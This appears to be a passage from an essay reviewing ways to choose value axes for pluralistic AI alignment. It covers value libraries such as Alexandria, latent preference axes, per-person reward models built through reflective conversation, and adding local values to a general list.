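Here rᵢ is how relevant value i is to the action, and dᵢ is how far the value supports or opposes it. This is linear scalarisation with a new set of axes for every situation. If someone considers lying to spare a friend's feelings, honesty might have a relevance of 0.9 and oppose the lie (−1), while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and supports it (+1). The total is −0.1, slightly against lying. A user who doesn't want a value to count can set its weight to zero.

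A model that finds new axes for each situation could solve the problem of missing values if its relevance scores are accurate. Kaleido's scores correlated only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who considered a value relevant. It had learned which values GPT-4 tends to mention for a situation, so the axis weights would mostly reflect those tendencies unless the user changed them.

People wrote the entries in *Alexandria*, a library of 78 values for social media feeds. The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists. Three of the lists were general: Rokeach's values, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The other three concerned recommender systems, Reddit communities and the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers removed values that a single post can't express, such as "diversity of content", which left 111. They then had a language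 model label posts from 100 people's feeds, and merged any two values whose labels had a correlation of at least 0.6.

A language model therefore influenced this list too, though less directly. If the model doesn't distinguish between two values, its labels for them will correlate and one will drop off the list. The threshold of 0.6 is also fairly low, because two values with that correlation share only 36 per cent of their variation.

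The full library of 78 values still had gaps. In the experiment with 257 people, most participants saw only one of the six lists, and 84 answers named a value that the participant felt was missing. The library had a counterpart for 55 of these, but it lacked others, including wealth, queerness and "cultural values". Schwartz's much shorter list of nineteen values does cover wealth, as control of resources.

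*Values in the Wild* (2025) catalogues thousands of values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expresses in real conversations. A few, mostly about competent and supportive help, stayed the same across contexts, while others appeared only in particular ones. A developer could use such a catalogue to check which values come up often enough for a scorer to learn them. It would be a poor source of axes for a community, because it describes what the assistant already does. If Claude rarely expresses a value that matters in southern Africa, the catalogue will underrepresent it.

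### Axes computed from data

Statistics can reduce a large inventory to a few axes, as lexical studies do with value words. Ye and colleagues derived five factors using a "generative psycho-lexical approach", in which language models both name the values and take the place of human respondents. The factors therefore describe the main ways models differ. Ye and colleagues designed them for that purpose, not for developers to offer to people as sliders.

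Another approach uses people's choices between replies instead of value words. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) cites earlier work that describes each user by hidden variables. In the simplest version, each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few scores, and a program estimates both the weights and the scores from people's choices.

Such axes are hard to name because many different sets of axes fit the same choices. Suppose a program finds two scores that seem to measure warmth and detail, and a user's weights on them are 0.5 and 0.25. A reply that scores 0.8 for warmth and 0.4 for detail gets

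0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5

The program could just as well have used the sum of the two scores (1.2) and their difference (0.4), with weights of 0.375 and 0.125:

0.375 × 1.2 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5

The totals will match for every reply, so data on this user's choices can't show which pair of axes is right. Yet people would understand a slider for warmth more easily than one for "warmth plus detail". Principal components analysis avoids the ambiguity by choosing uncorrelated axes that account for as much variation as possible. That is a mathematical convention, and the resulting axes may not match ideas people have.

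Someone has to name each axis found in the data by reading the replies at both ends. An axis named "respect" might also reflect length or a formal style, because those features often occur together in the data. The data also have to cover the relevant subjects, since even a million choices about recipes and computer code won't produce an axis for filial piety.

Unnamed axes can still predict choices well. In the Swiss travel data, the network without named values reproduced far more choices than the weights on time, cost and comfort did. Unnamed axes are a reasonable option if a system only needs to please each user, but a community can't debate how much weight each axis should get without knowing what it stands for.

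### A reward model for each person

Blair and colleagues take personalisation further by giving each person a separate reward model, based on a conversation. In their first study, 21 participants judged whether a character on a simulated apple farm behaved respectfully. The farm is a grid of 36 squares, and four characters each own an orchard. The procedure works like this:

1. The participant sees several varied examples of the character's behaviour and explains why each is or isn't respectful.
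2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others to consider. The participant responds and may revise earlier answers.
3. The system finds the example it is least sure about and has the participant judge that one too.
4. The whole conversation becomes the prompt for a language model, which then judges new behaviour as that participant would.

In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The table shows how often each method matched a person's own judgements. In the apple farm figures, respectful and disrespectful cases count equally, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

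| Method | Apple farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second result is uncertain because the study had only nine participants. On the apple farm, the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, probably because people meant such different things by "respect". The researchers identified 12 features that participants used, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. One person relied on that feature alone, while three used seven features each. Only two participants used exactly the same set.

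This is some of the clearest evidence against assuming a shared grounding. All the participants came from one Canadian university, and the world they judged contained little more than apples and rubbish. Respect for ageing parents is far more complicated than anything in that world, and the members of a society vary far more than the participants did.

For the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, the ordinary networks did much better. Participants took about 14 seconds to label a case, so the 30 labels needed to train a network would take about seven minutes, compared with over 18 minutes for the conversation. A newer language model might narrow the gap in accuracy.

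Several participants also broadened their idea of respect during the conversations, after the model suggested features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But if one model interviews a whole community, its suggestions could make people's definitions more alike, and the result would look like a value they already shared.

A personal reward model also loses most of the benefits of named axes. It has no axis weights to adjust, and people can't easily compare two people's models or explain how a group reached a decision. One compromise would be to keep the shared label "respect" and sort people into a few groups by what they mean by it, much as the formal model sorts them by their weights.

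### Adding local axes to a general list

A developer can also keep an existing list of values as a core and add local axes, which seems to suit the way people talk about values. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants named values tied to research work, such as scientific integrity and reliability, as well as broader commitments such as sustainability and respect. All the groups named common scientific values but differed in the other values they discussed.

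The core may be more useful for broader issues. In the Dutch comparison, the raters found Schwartz's values more helpful for Covid policy, which affected nearly every part of life, than for energy policy. They also rated "fairness" useful for both issues, so a local list can be a source of possible additions to the core.

*Alexandria* comes closest to testing a hybrid list, since its library combines general values with ones specific to online life. Of its 12 interviewees, 10 preferred the full library to the single list they had been using. But everyone tried the single list first, and the library was much longer than any one list, so we can't tell from the interviews whether people liked the mixture or just having more values to choose from. A fairer test would give one group a general list plus five local values, and another group the same list plus five more general values.

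Adding local axes makes communities harder to compare, even on the values they share. Suppose two towns use Schwartz's ten values and one of them adds filial piety. Its residents may move weight from tradition to the new axis, just as *Alexandria*'s users gave equality far less weight when they had more specific alternatives. A researcher who looked only at the weights on tradition would wrongly conclude that this town is less traditional. One solution is to record both towns' weights on the ten shared values before anyone sees the local axes. Researchers would compare those weights, and the system would use a second set that includes the local axes.

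Local methods could reach the people the large questionnaires missed, but these projects mostly haven't done so. They relied on Dutch researchers, MIT students, American online panels and students in Ontario. Even when the right community takes part, its most confident members may decide what goes on the list. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce existing power relations, and suggest smaller sessions for people who might otherwise stay quiet. They also had participants rank their own top axes before the discussion and rank the group's axes afterwards. A developer could compare the two rankings to see whose concerns had dropped out.
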